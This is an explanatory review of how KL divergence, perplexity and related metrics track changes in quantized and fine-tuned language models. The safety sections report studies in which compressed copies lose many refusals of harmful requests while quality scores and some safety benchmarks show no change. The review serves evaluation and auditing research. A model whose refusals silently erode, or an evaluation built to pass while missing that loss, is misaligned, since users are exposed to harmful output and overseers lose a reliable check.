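Repetition can make a bad reply look faithful. Once a model starts repeating a phrase, the next token is easy to predict, so both models agree on it. In one of Kaplan's pilot tests, a reply that got stuck in a loop had a lower perplexity (1.151) than the original's reply (1.239). About 23% of the 3-bit Llama copy's replies were repetitive, compared with 7% of the original's. Among the copy's Chinese replies, those with higher agreement tended to be worse.

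### Coding agents and the timeout problem

Loops matter more for coding agents, which write many replies in a row and act on each one. Schwartz (2026) began testing quantized models for *auto-bench* after a copy of Gemma 4 kept getting stuck in loops or calling tools with the wrong syntax. In the second part, Schwartz ran the original Qwen3.5-2B and 21 quantized copies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, with one attempt per problem.

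| Version | KL (nats) | Problems solved | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (BF16) | – | 28 | 47 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.0012 | 37 | 46 |
| 6-bit (UD-Q6_K_XL) | 0.0020 | 29 | 35 |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 0.0035 | 58 | 62 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 0.0082 | 62 | 61 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_S) | 0.0274 | 19 | 38 |
| 2-bit (UD-IQ2_XXS) | 0.7018 | 1 | 371 |

KL divergence identified the useless 2-bit copy, but it didn't rank the better copies by how many problems they solved. The 5-bit copy solved more than twice as many problems as the original, a gap of nearly four standard errors. Schwartz suggests that some quantization may be beneficial. But each copy was run only once, so differences in run conditions could look like differences between copies. One 6-bit copy solved twice as many problems as the other, which makes the ranking hard to trust.

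The results for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B show how much timeouts can matter. Schwartz's *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* reports that the 16-bit version in llama.cpp's file format solved 181 of 500 problems, while the 5-bit copy solved 194 and the 8-bit copy 202. But 275 of the 16-bit version's runs timed out, compared with 8 and 11 for the copies. If none of the timed-out runs counted as solved, the 16-bit version solved 80% of the problems on which it didn't time out, and the 8-bit copy 41%. This comparison favors the 16-bit version, because the problems it finished in time were probably easier.

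After reading the logs, Schwartz suspected that the timeouts might not be real failures and planned to repeat the test with fewer agents running at once. Migdał had a similar problem on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where many runs exceeded a 900-second limit. A limit on tokens or steps would still penalize a model that loops, but a busy or slow server would no longer affect which copy looks better.

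## Do these metrics reveal changes in refusal and other safety behaviour?

A compressed copy of a model can stop refusing many harmful requests while its perplexity and text quality hardly change. Average KL divergence and top-token agreement measured on ordinary text can also miss this change, because harmful requests are rare in such text.

Averages over many prompts can hide a large change in refusal on one of them. Suppose a copy matches the original on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts and differs by 5 nats per token on the remaining one. If all the replies are equally long, the average KL is 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats. Yang and colleagues measured twice that between two runs of an unchanged model with different batch sizes. Top-token agreement would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. But if the only choice on that one prompt were between refusing and complying, a difference of 5 nats could mean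 that the original refuses 99% of the time and the copy 0.6%.

Wikipedia articles contain no refusals at all, so the KL divergence that llama.cpp's contributors usually report doesn't measure refusal directly.

Testing only on harmful requests helps, but averaging over tokens still hides part of the change. Under teacher forcing, both models are given the original's refusal, and once a refusal has begun, both are likely to continue it similarly. If the first token of a 200-token refusal has a KL of 5 nats and the others have 0.01, the average is 0.035 nats, which is ordinary for a 4-bit copy, even though this copy would have begun its own reply differently.

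Refusals can also change when KL divergence is very small. Suppose the original model assigns 52% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 48% to one that begins a compliant answer, and the copy reverses these probabilities. KL divergence at that position is only 0.003 nats, but under greedy decoding the original refuses and the copy complies.

### Text quality and refusal in 51 model versions

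*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether developers can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, including six baselines. The six models have 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the formats are llama.cpp's, from 16 bits down to 2, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ.

Kadadekar measured quality with a coherence score, BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference text, and ROUGE-L, which compares their wording. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to prompts designed to get around refusal, truthfulness and social bias.

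In nine versions, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points:

| Model | Format | BERTScore (points) | Refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
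| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only text quality could have approved all nine versions. A tenth, a 2-bit Mistral, fell just outside the quality limit, and its refusal rate dropped by 11.4 points.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, for 36 pairs of measures. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is close to what unrelated measures would produce, since all six models would then have correlations of the same sign in only about one pair in 32. Each correlation rests on only a few formats, so the result doesn't prove that quality and safety are unrelated. But developers can't rely on a quality measure to indicate safety if the direction of the correlation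 changes from model to model.

Google's Gemma 3 12B labelled the replies. To check the labels, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of the replies. The two models' labels matched 89.9% of the time overall, 91.1% for refusal and 73.8% for truthfulness. None of the ten versions changed category after relabelling.

The size of the changes is less certain. The refusal figures in the table come from a direct measure of refusal. By the first judge's labels, the largest change was 57 points and no Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit Llama would not have reached the study's 10-point limit. For a 4-bit Mistral, the refusal rate from matching refusal phrases differed by 65 points from the rate based on the judge's labels. No person labelled the replies, and two language models can make the same mistakes.

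Seven of the nine versions come from the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, and two from the 34 llama.cpp copies. Kadadekar ran the two groups in different software. Quantization is unlikely to raise BERTScore by 8 points, so differences in software or prompt formatting may explain part of the largest changes. Changes with those causes would not be effects of rounding, but a developer who converts a model would still want to know about them.

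Kadadekar proposes a warning index based on how a compressed copy words its refusals. The index combines changes in four features: how often refusals start with the most common opening, how many different openings there are, how evenly they are spread, and how long the refusals are. It flagged all ten copies with hidden losses and put 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and limits using the same data. Recalculating the weights with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, but this doesn't test the choice of features or limits. The number of different openings alone caught nine of the ten. Calculating the index also requires the copy's replies to harmful requests, so the index saves only the work of judging those replies.

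### Perplexity and the KV cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, compares refusal with perplexity when only the cache is quantized and the weights stay unchanged. It covers eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts. Its main measure is the share of the original's refusals that turn into compliance:

lost refusals = (prompts the original refuses and the copy answers) / (prompts the original refuses).

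With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose to only 1.03 times the original's. Perplexity can also rise sharply while refusal barely changes. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose to 31.0, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. For Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal collapsed at 6 bits and perplexity rose to 1,803 times the original's.

Lost refusals don't include the prompts that only the copy refuses, so small values may be noise. Noise can't explain the largest changes, since Qwen lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits and only 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit cache. Mistral lost 15.2%, but we would need the number of new refusals to tell how much of that was a net loss.

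The number of bits is also a poor guide to how many refusals a model loses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested two 8-bit floating-point cache formats with Qwen in vLLM. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with the format that has fewer digits of precision and 7.1% with the other. Gemma 2 9B kept almost all its refusals down to 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits.

The proposed explanation is that refusal depends on a few directions in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading text), whereas perplexity depends on all of them. If the signal in those few directions is much weaker than average, rounding noise can overwhelm it while leaving most of the model's other computations intact. By this account, refusal could be 100 to 1,000 times as sensitive to noise as the activations as a whole.

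Experiments on single layers support the idea that the damage can be concentrated in a few layers. Quantizing only the first layer's cache to 3 bits made Qwen comply with 68.8% of the requests it had refused. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 reduced the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. In Yi 1.5 9B, 33 of the 48 layers each caused losses above 10% when quantized alone, so protecting a few layers would help less.

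A test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. At 2 bits, Yi's refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, yet it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. It had lost much of its ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, which might not be visible from a single refusal rate.

### Telling a shift from noise

A quantized copy of a model can change whether it refuses many individual prompts without becoming more or less likely to refuse overall. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separates the two effects by comparing each 4-bit copy with both its original and an 8-bit copy. The study tests three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them.

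The model was tested in two settings. The first supplied a harmful request and the opening words of a cooperative reply, to test whether the model would continue it. The second used prompts designed to get around refusal, and the model wrote the reply from the beginning. A language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked, and McNemar's test compared the paired results.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
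|---|---|---|---|
| **Opening supplied, 562 prompts** | | | |
| 8-bit: replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| 8-bit: labels changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit: compliance (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit: labels changed | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 4-bit: compliance (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| **Model begins the reply, 400 prompts** | | | |
| 4-bit: compliance (points) | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

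Most of the 8-bit replies differed in wording from the original's, and 3% to 10% of the labels changed. But changes towards complying and towards refusing nearly cancelled out, so none of the 8-bit compliance rates differed reliably from the original's. Regenerating 100 of the original's replies gave identical text for both models checked, so random variation in the software didn't cause the differences. Kaya attributes the changed labels to replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where one early token can decide the outcome.

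When the opening of the reply was supplied, 18.5% of the 4-bit Llama's labels changed, but its compliance rate stayed exactly the same. When the model wrote the opening itself, compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷). The 8-bit copy's compliance rate on the same prompts did not differ reliably from the original's.

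Kaya had first noticed the effect on 200 prompts and then tested it on 400 new ones. Llama's drop shrank from 14.5 points to 10.3 but remained clear. Qwen3-4B's rise in compliance shrank from 10 points to 3.8 and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The first set alone would have suggested two large effects in opposite directions.

The 4-bit copy of Llama complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2%, compared with 9.5%). Its refusals of plain harmless requests hardly changed. It seems to have become more sensitive to the style of the prompts without getting better at recognising harm.

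The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift depends on who labels the replies. The judge's labels showed a rise of 6.2 points, while Kaya's blind labels showed one of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya had cut replies off at 128 tokens, so many ended soon after they began to comply. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained harmful content, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. A third judge's labels also showed a rise. Kaya was the only human annotator, so the human labels reflect one person's threshold.

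### Shuffled, mirrored and scaled rounding errors

A 4-bit copy of a model could behave differently because of how much its weights changed overall, or because of the particular pattern of rounding errors. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaya changed the original model's weights by controlled amounts.

Suppose a weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.40, an error of +0.03. The mirrored model uses 0.34 instead, with an error of the same size in the opposite direction. At half scale the weight is 0.385, and at double scale it is 0.43. Written for all the weights W and their rounding errors E, each altered model is

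W + aE,

where a is −1 for the mirror, 0 for the original and 1 for the 4-bit copy. Kaya also made three shuffled models, which move the errors around within small groups of weights, and three that replace them with random noise of the same size.

The table shows results for the setting where each model's refusal had shifted. The log loss is the average negative log probability of the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

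| Scale of the error (a) | Qwen2.5-3B: compliance (points) | Qwen2.5-3B: rise in log loss (nats per token) | Llama 3.2 3B: compliance (points) | Llama 3.2 3B: rise in log loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| ½ | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| 1 | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| 2 | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

Increasing the rounding error made the shift larger, and reversing the error changed the shift's sign. Neither mirrored model differed reliably from the original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit copies. The six shuffled and random models averaged close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific error and not just on its size.

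The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Compliance changed by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points in Llama's three shuffled models, an average of about half the real shift. It changed by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 points in the three Llama models with random noise. The near-zero average across all six models therefore combines two groups that behaved differently, and part of Llama's shift may come from features that shuffling preserves. Six models also give only a rough idea of what other errors of the same size would do.

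The random changes averaged out across possible copies, but individual changes were still large enough to matter. A developer releases one copy, and that copy's change affects its users regardless of the average.

### Neither bits nor likelihood predicts the shift

At 4 bits, Llama's log loss rose the least of the three models, but its compliance changed the most. At half the real quantization error, its log loss rose by only 0.005 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 0.5%, while compliance fell by 5.8 points. Conversely, the 4-bit floating-point format MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's log loss by 0.265 nats per token, more than any other working format, but its compliance fell by only 0.7 points.

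These figures are also indirect evidence about KL divergence, which equals the expected rise in log loss on text sampled from the original model. Kaya's replies came from greedy decoding instead of sampling, so the rise in log loss on them doesn't exactly equal the KL divergence, but KL divergence on the same harmless replies would probably have given little warning either.

Bits per weight was no better a guide to changes in refusal. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B used 5.00 bits per weight. The one made with Apple's MLX software complied 4.1 points more often than the original, while the one in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format complied 1.2 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. AWQ and the standard MLX format both used 4.50 bits, but AWQ reproduced the MLX format's shift only in Qwen (+4.8 points), not in Llama (+1.0).

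Q4_K_M caused no reliable shift in either model that Kaya tested with it, although the two copies changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. In Kadadekar's study, no Q4_K_M copy's judged refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, but one of the six copies failed the study's wider safety checks. These results are encouraging for a very common format, but they cover only small models.

Measuring a model's activations was not a reliable substitute for reading its replies. Kaya tracked the direction in the activations most closely associated with refusal. The activations of the 4-bit copies shifted along this direction as expected, but so did those of several copies whose behaviour had not changed. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction remained almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

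### Shrinking and shifting margins

The results make more sense if we treat refusal as a decision with a margin. Let m be the gap in log probability between refusing and complying, positive when the model prefers to refuse. The shrinking of margins that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found follows a simple rule, which Khan and Tiwari give as

m′ ≈ c·m + b,

where m′ is the copy's margin and c is usually below one. Shrinking alone reverses no decision, but the offset b moves all margins in the same direction and can.

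Suppose c is 0.8 and b is −0.5. A firm refusal with a margin of 2.0 falls to 1.1 and remains a refusal. A weak refusal with a margin of 0.5 falls to −0.1 and becomes compliance. A prompt with a margin of −0.5, which the original model answered, falls to −0.9 and still gets an answer. Every reversal is therefore from refusal to compliance. If b were positive, the reversals would be from compliance to refusal.

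Random noise moves margins in both directions. If the original model has about as many weak refusals as weak decisions to comply, noise changes many individual labels but barely changes the overall refusal rate. This would fit Kaya's 8-bit copies. Noise plus an offset in one direction would fit the 4-bit shifts, including their reversal when the error is mirrored. This is an interpretation, because Kaya did not measure margins.

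The rule worked well for the 16 language models that Blagojevich and Sunderland mention. But Kaya reports that Wu and colleagues also found that quantization affects some kinds of decision more than others, so a rule fitted to exam questions may not work for refusal. For Laya, the small model that Khan and Tiwari tested, c was between 0.95 and 1.01, so rounding mostly shifted the margins and barely shrank them. The fitted rule still predicted flip rates on new questions to within 1.3 points.

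Predictions based on noise alone can underestimate the number of changes. For one 4-bit chat model acting as a judge, Shewale and colleagues' formula predicted a change rate of 23.6%, but the observed rate was 37.6%. Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam (2026) found a similar result for refusal when they compared random noise with real 4-bit errors. Real quantization reversed more first-token decisions than noise predicted, and the weakest refusals failed first.

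### Why safety audits disagree

*Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization method it tested reduced safety, while Kaya found one model that complied more, one that complied less and one with no significant shift. These results can all be correct because the audits tested different quantized copies, each with its own rounding error.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) show in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* how much the best quantization method depends on the model. They tested 4-bit copies of two models on 1,067 questions that a safe model should usually decline. Gemma 2 27B labelled the replies as safe or unsafe, matching human experts' labels 92% of the time.

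| 4-bit method | Llama 3.1 8B: safe replies | Mistral 7B: safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so auditing only one of the models would not have identified the safest method for the other.

The prompts also affect the result. Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B copy shifted only when the reply's opening was supplied, while the Llama copy shifted only when it wrote the opening itself. Two auditors using different tests on the same copy could therefore reach different conclusions.

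Labels such as "4-bit" also make results harder to compare, because copies with the same label can be compressed by different amounts. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured the actual size of several quantized files and found that a "4-bit" Qwen3.6-27B used 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" one used 2.8. Correcting for this wouldn't remove the disagreement, since Kaya found different results at exactly the same number of bits.

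Many audits count individual changes without a control. Based on Kaya's evidence, an auditor could see 10% of labels change in a harmless 8-bit copy and call this a loss of safety. Another auditor who looked only at the overall rate would find no effect. Reporting changes in both directions, along with the same counts for an 8-bit copy, would reconcile the two findings.

### Safety benchmarks can miss the same changes

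A safety score can be as misleading as perplexity if the test doesn't involve the behaviour that changed. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had been deliberately removed. It averaged 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original. But on open questions, the share of safe replies fell from 93.1% to 63.3%, and human experts rated 37.0% of its replies unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original.

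The multiple-choice test measures whether a model knows which answer is safe, but a model can keep that knowledge and still answer harmful requests. High top-token agreement on the answer letters would not show that refusal behaviour is unchanged either, because the model never has to decide whether to refuse.

Medical tests also show that a quantized model can keep most of its knowledge while refusing less. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's medical exam accuracy fell the least of any model's at 4 bits, by 1.7%, but it was one of two models whose refusal of harmful medical requests fell substantially. The five original models differed from each other even more, refusing between 10.2% and 74.9% of the requests, so a copy can match its original closely and still refuse very little.

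Refusal tests are also a poor measure of social bias. Ferrara compressed Qwen3.6-27B to as low as 1.1 bits per weight. The quantized copies still refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer about 97% of the time on a multiple-choice test. But in open-ended replies in eight languages, an independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of the 4-bit copy's answers, 26.7% of the 2-bit copy's and 26.6% of the 1-bit copy's.

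These figures show that the short tests miss stereotypes in open-ended writing. The rate hardly changed between the 4-bit and 1-bit copies, so the figures don't show that compression causes the stereotypes. A smaller judge found a steady rise, from 4.2% to 5.3% to 7.8%, but it missed most of the stereotypes that the independent judge found. Ferrara treats the effect of compression as provisional, although the paper's abstract describes increased bias as the main side effect of quantization.

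### Measuring divergence on the safety prompts

Most of these studies compare refusal with perplexity, likelihood, text similarity or accuracy, not with KL divergence or top-token agreement on the safety prompts themselves. They therefore show that an average over harmless text is a poor safety check, but not whether token-level metrics could work on suitable prompts.

Of the existing measurements, the position of the first differing token comes closest to revealing changes in safety behaviour. With a quantized cache, Qwen 2.5 7B's replies to harmful requests differed from the first token, as mentioned earlier, but *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* found that Mistral's first differed anywhere from the 1st to the 31st token. Measuring only the first token would therefore work much better for Qwen than for Mistral.

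The acceptance rate in speculative decoding also didn't reveal a loss of refusals. When the main model was Qwen with a 4-bit cache, its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, but the acceptance rate was still plausible at 23.5%. The acceptance rate compares the main model with its draft model, not with its own 16-bit version, so this result doesn't show whether measuring agreement with the 16-bit version would have revealed the problem.

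A more direct test would calculate KL divergence at each token of the original model's replies to harmful requests. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* did this for mathematics problems and found the highest divergence at words where the reasoning could change direction. On harmful requests, the same method would show whether a copy differs most at the words that begin a refusal. Reporting the first few tokens separately would keep the rest of the reply from diluting the result.

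As with benchmark answers, KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change. If the original model refuses half the time and complies otherwise, copies that refuse 40% and 60% of the time both have a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Top-token agreement also counts a lost refusal and a new one alike. An evaluator would need to record the signed change in the refusal margin on both harmful and harmless requests.

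Even a signed margin at the first token would not replace complete replies. In Kaya's study, for example, many of Qwen2.5-3B's replies opened like refusals and then began to comply. An evaluator could use token-level metrics to find the prompts with the weakest refusals, then generate and read the replies to those prompts, but the refusal rate has to be measured on a fixed set of prompts chosen in advance.

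That set of prompts needs to be fairly large. If 18% of labels change, as in two of Kaya's 4-bit copies, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall in refusal requires about 450 prompts (6.2 × 0.18 / 0.05², using the earlier sample-size formula). Detecting a 2-point fall would take about 2,800.

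## Do the same metrics work for fine-tuned and distilled models?

KL divergence and top-token agreement can also measure how far a fine-tuned or distilled model is from another model. But a large distance is no longer a sign of damage, because fine-tuning is meant to change the model. It matters whether the change stayed within the new task or also affected other behaviour, and a single distance doesn't show that.

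The formulas that link the metrics also become less reliable. Compression widens the margin between the top two tokens about as often as it narrows it, whereas training shifts the margin in a chosen direction. In the earlier example, margin changes of 0.4 nats flipped 2% of the top tokens because only half of the changes narrowed the margin. If training always favoured the second token, 4% would flip, and if it always favoured the first, none would. The KL divergence could be about the same in all three cases.

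### One scale for many kinds of model

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared training checkpoints, quantized copies, fine-tuned models and unrelated models on one scale. They used 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and calculated the log probability that each model gives to each whole passage. Let dᵢ be the difference between two models' log probabilities for passage i. Then

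KL per passage ≈ ½ Var(dᵢ),

where the variance is taken over the passages. The passages average 972 bytes, so dividing by 972 × ln 2, or 674, converts the result from nats per passage to bits per byte. If the differences for three passages were 12, 2 and −2 nats, the variance would be 34.7 and the estimate 17.3 nats, or 0.026 bits per byte. The variance ignores the average difference, so a model that beats another by the same amount on every passage is at distance zero from it.

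| Models compared | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 |
| Pythia 410M, different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model and its original | 0.40 |
| 8-bit copy and its original | 0.44 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
| 4-bit copy and its original | 0.49 |
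| Random pairs from the same family | 0.95 |
| Random pairs from any family | 2.2 |

The mean for fine-tuned models was 1.5, far above the median, so a few of them had moved a long way.

Measurements on single tokens make it hard to believe the table's implication that 8-bit quantization changes a model slightly more than fine-tuning does. Assuming roughly four bytes per token, Dutta and colleagues' figures for Llama 2 13B, from the same quantization library, come to only 0.002 bits per byte at 8 bits and 0.011 at 4 bits. Kishino and colleagues' medians are about 200 and 45 times as large, and they barely differ between 8 bits and 4.

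The likely reason is that the half-variance rule holds only for small changes, and small changes per token add up to a larger one over a whole passage. At 0.44 bits per byte, the passage differences have a standard deviation of 24 nats, which is only about 0.1 nats per token. If a copy is consistently a little worse on code than on prose, the small differences within a passage add up in the same direction. The variance of the passage differences then grows with the square of passage length, while the true KL grows only in proportion to length. A software difference between the two sets of runs could have a similar effect. The scale therefore seems better suited to comparing clearly different models than to judging compressed copies.

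Kishino and colleagues also conclude that quantization is a structured change rather than random noise. Among eight Llama 2 models, 8-bit quantization raised and lowered the probabilities of nearly the same passages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would mean identical patterns). For nine models picked from any family, the average was 0.67. This is compatible with Felicio's finding that compression acts like noise on token choices, because a copy can get worse on predictable kinds of text while its margins widen about as often as they narrow.

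The distance between models trained from different random seeds is a useful reference because those models share the same design and training data. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) calculated KL token by token for small Pythia models and found values of about 0.41, presumably in nats, for tokens in the middle of the KL ranking. Kishino and colleagues' 0.12 bits per byte is about 0.33 nats per token, so the two methods roughly agree here. Two models of similar quality can therefore be about as far apart as Llama 3 8B and its badly damaged 2-bit copy (0.445 nats).

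### KL divergence and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. This would be useful because nobody can test everything the original model could do.

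They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce answers from another source, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it writes its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, varying the learning rate and other settings, and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had forgotten much less. A quadratic curve in KL accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting across both methods.

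A much smaller network allowed a more thorough test, with about 500 runs per method. The network was first trained on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, and was then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

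| Measure of change | Share of variance in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL, original first | 0.96 |
| KL, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Total variation predicted token flips better than KL did in compressed models, but here it does worse, possibly because it has an upper limit. Suppose the original model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. If fine-tuning raises one of them to 92% and lowers the others to 2% each, total variation is 0.72 and KL is 1.5 nats. If further fine-tuning raises that digit to 99.6% and lowers the others to 0.1% each, total variation rises only to 0.80, but KL rises to 3.9 nats.

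A correlation like this could arise simply because longer training or a higher learning rate increases both KL and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore calculated, for each image, the correct labelling closest to the original network's probabilities. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. This is better evidence than the correlation because only the target answers changed. However, the network was tiny, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a larger KL on the new task should damage old abilities.

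Part of the distance is unavoidable if the model is to improve. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), on models that learn from their own improved answers, splits the KL over whole answers exactly. Let z be the original's success rate on a question and α the fine-tuned model's. Then

KL = z ln(z/α) + (1 − z) ln[(1 − z)/(1 − α)] + z KL₊ + (1 − z) KL₋,

where KL₊ compares the two models' probabilities among correct answers only, and KL₋ does the same among wrong ones. Going from 50% to 90% success costs at least 0.51 nats. Anything beyond that comes from changing which correct answers the model prefers, or which wrong ones. RL tends to keep this part small, because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. Supervised training can move the model towards correct answers that it would rarely have written.

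### Challenges to the forgetting law

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgets less than supervised training, but their figures only partly support KL as a predictor of forgetting. They trained models to follow instructions (IFEval), answer MMLU questions or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. The supervised training used either the model's own correct replies or replies from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the loss in points, followed by the KL on the new task.

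| Model and new task | SFT on own replies | SFT on larger model's replies | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
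| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

In every row, RL has both the smallest KL and the smallest loss. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. The figures are even less comparable across tasks. A Llama model lost nothing at a KL of 70.6, while a Qwen model lost 14 points at 3.0. Values this large are presumably sums over whole replies, so longer replies would give larger values. The overall correlation between KL and loss was 0.52.

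These pairs of models also differed in how well they had learned the new task, and *Denser ≠ Better* assumes the law only for models that are equally good at that task. Even so, a KL value from one task can't serve as a threshold for another.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a contrary result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, and the RL version kept more of its old abilities than the supervised version, even though its KL from the original was larger. The RL version also kept 72.5% of the attention heads that the original had used for the task, compared with 59.0% for the supervised version. But their RL training started from a model already trained with supervision, so its larger total distance from the original is less surprising. They also measured KL on the old tasks rather than the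 new one, and they don't report the KL values. Because the result comes from a single model, it is a reason for caution about linking KL to forgetting but doesn't refute the link.

If KL caused forgetting directly, penalising it during training should reliably reduce forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) penalised KL while teaching four models new facts from 5,000 invented news passages. The table shows the models' instruction-following scores.

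| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.7 | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3 | 68.1 | 64.9 |

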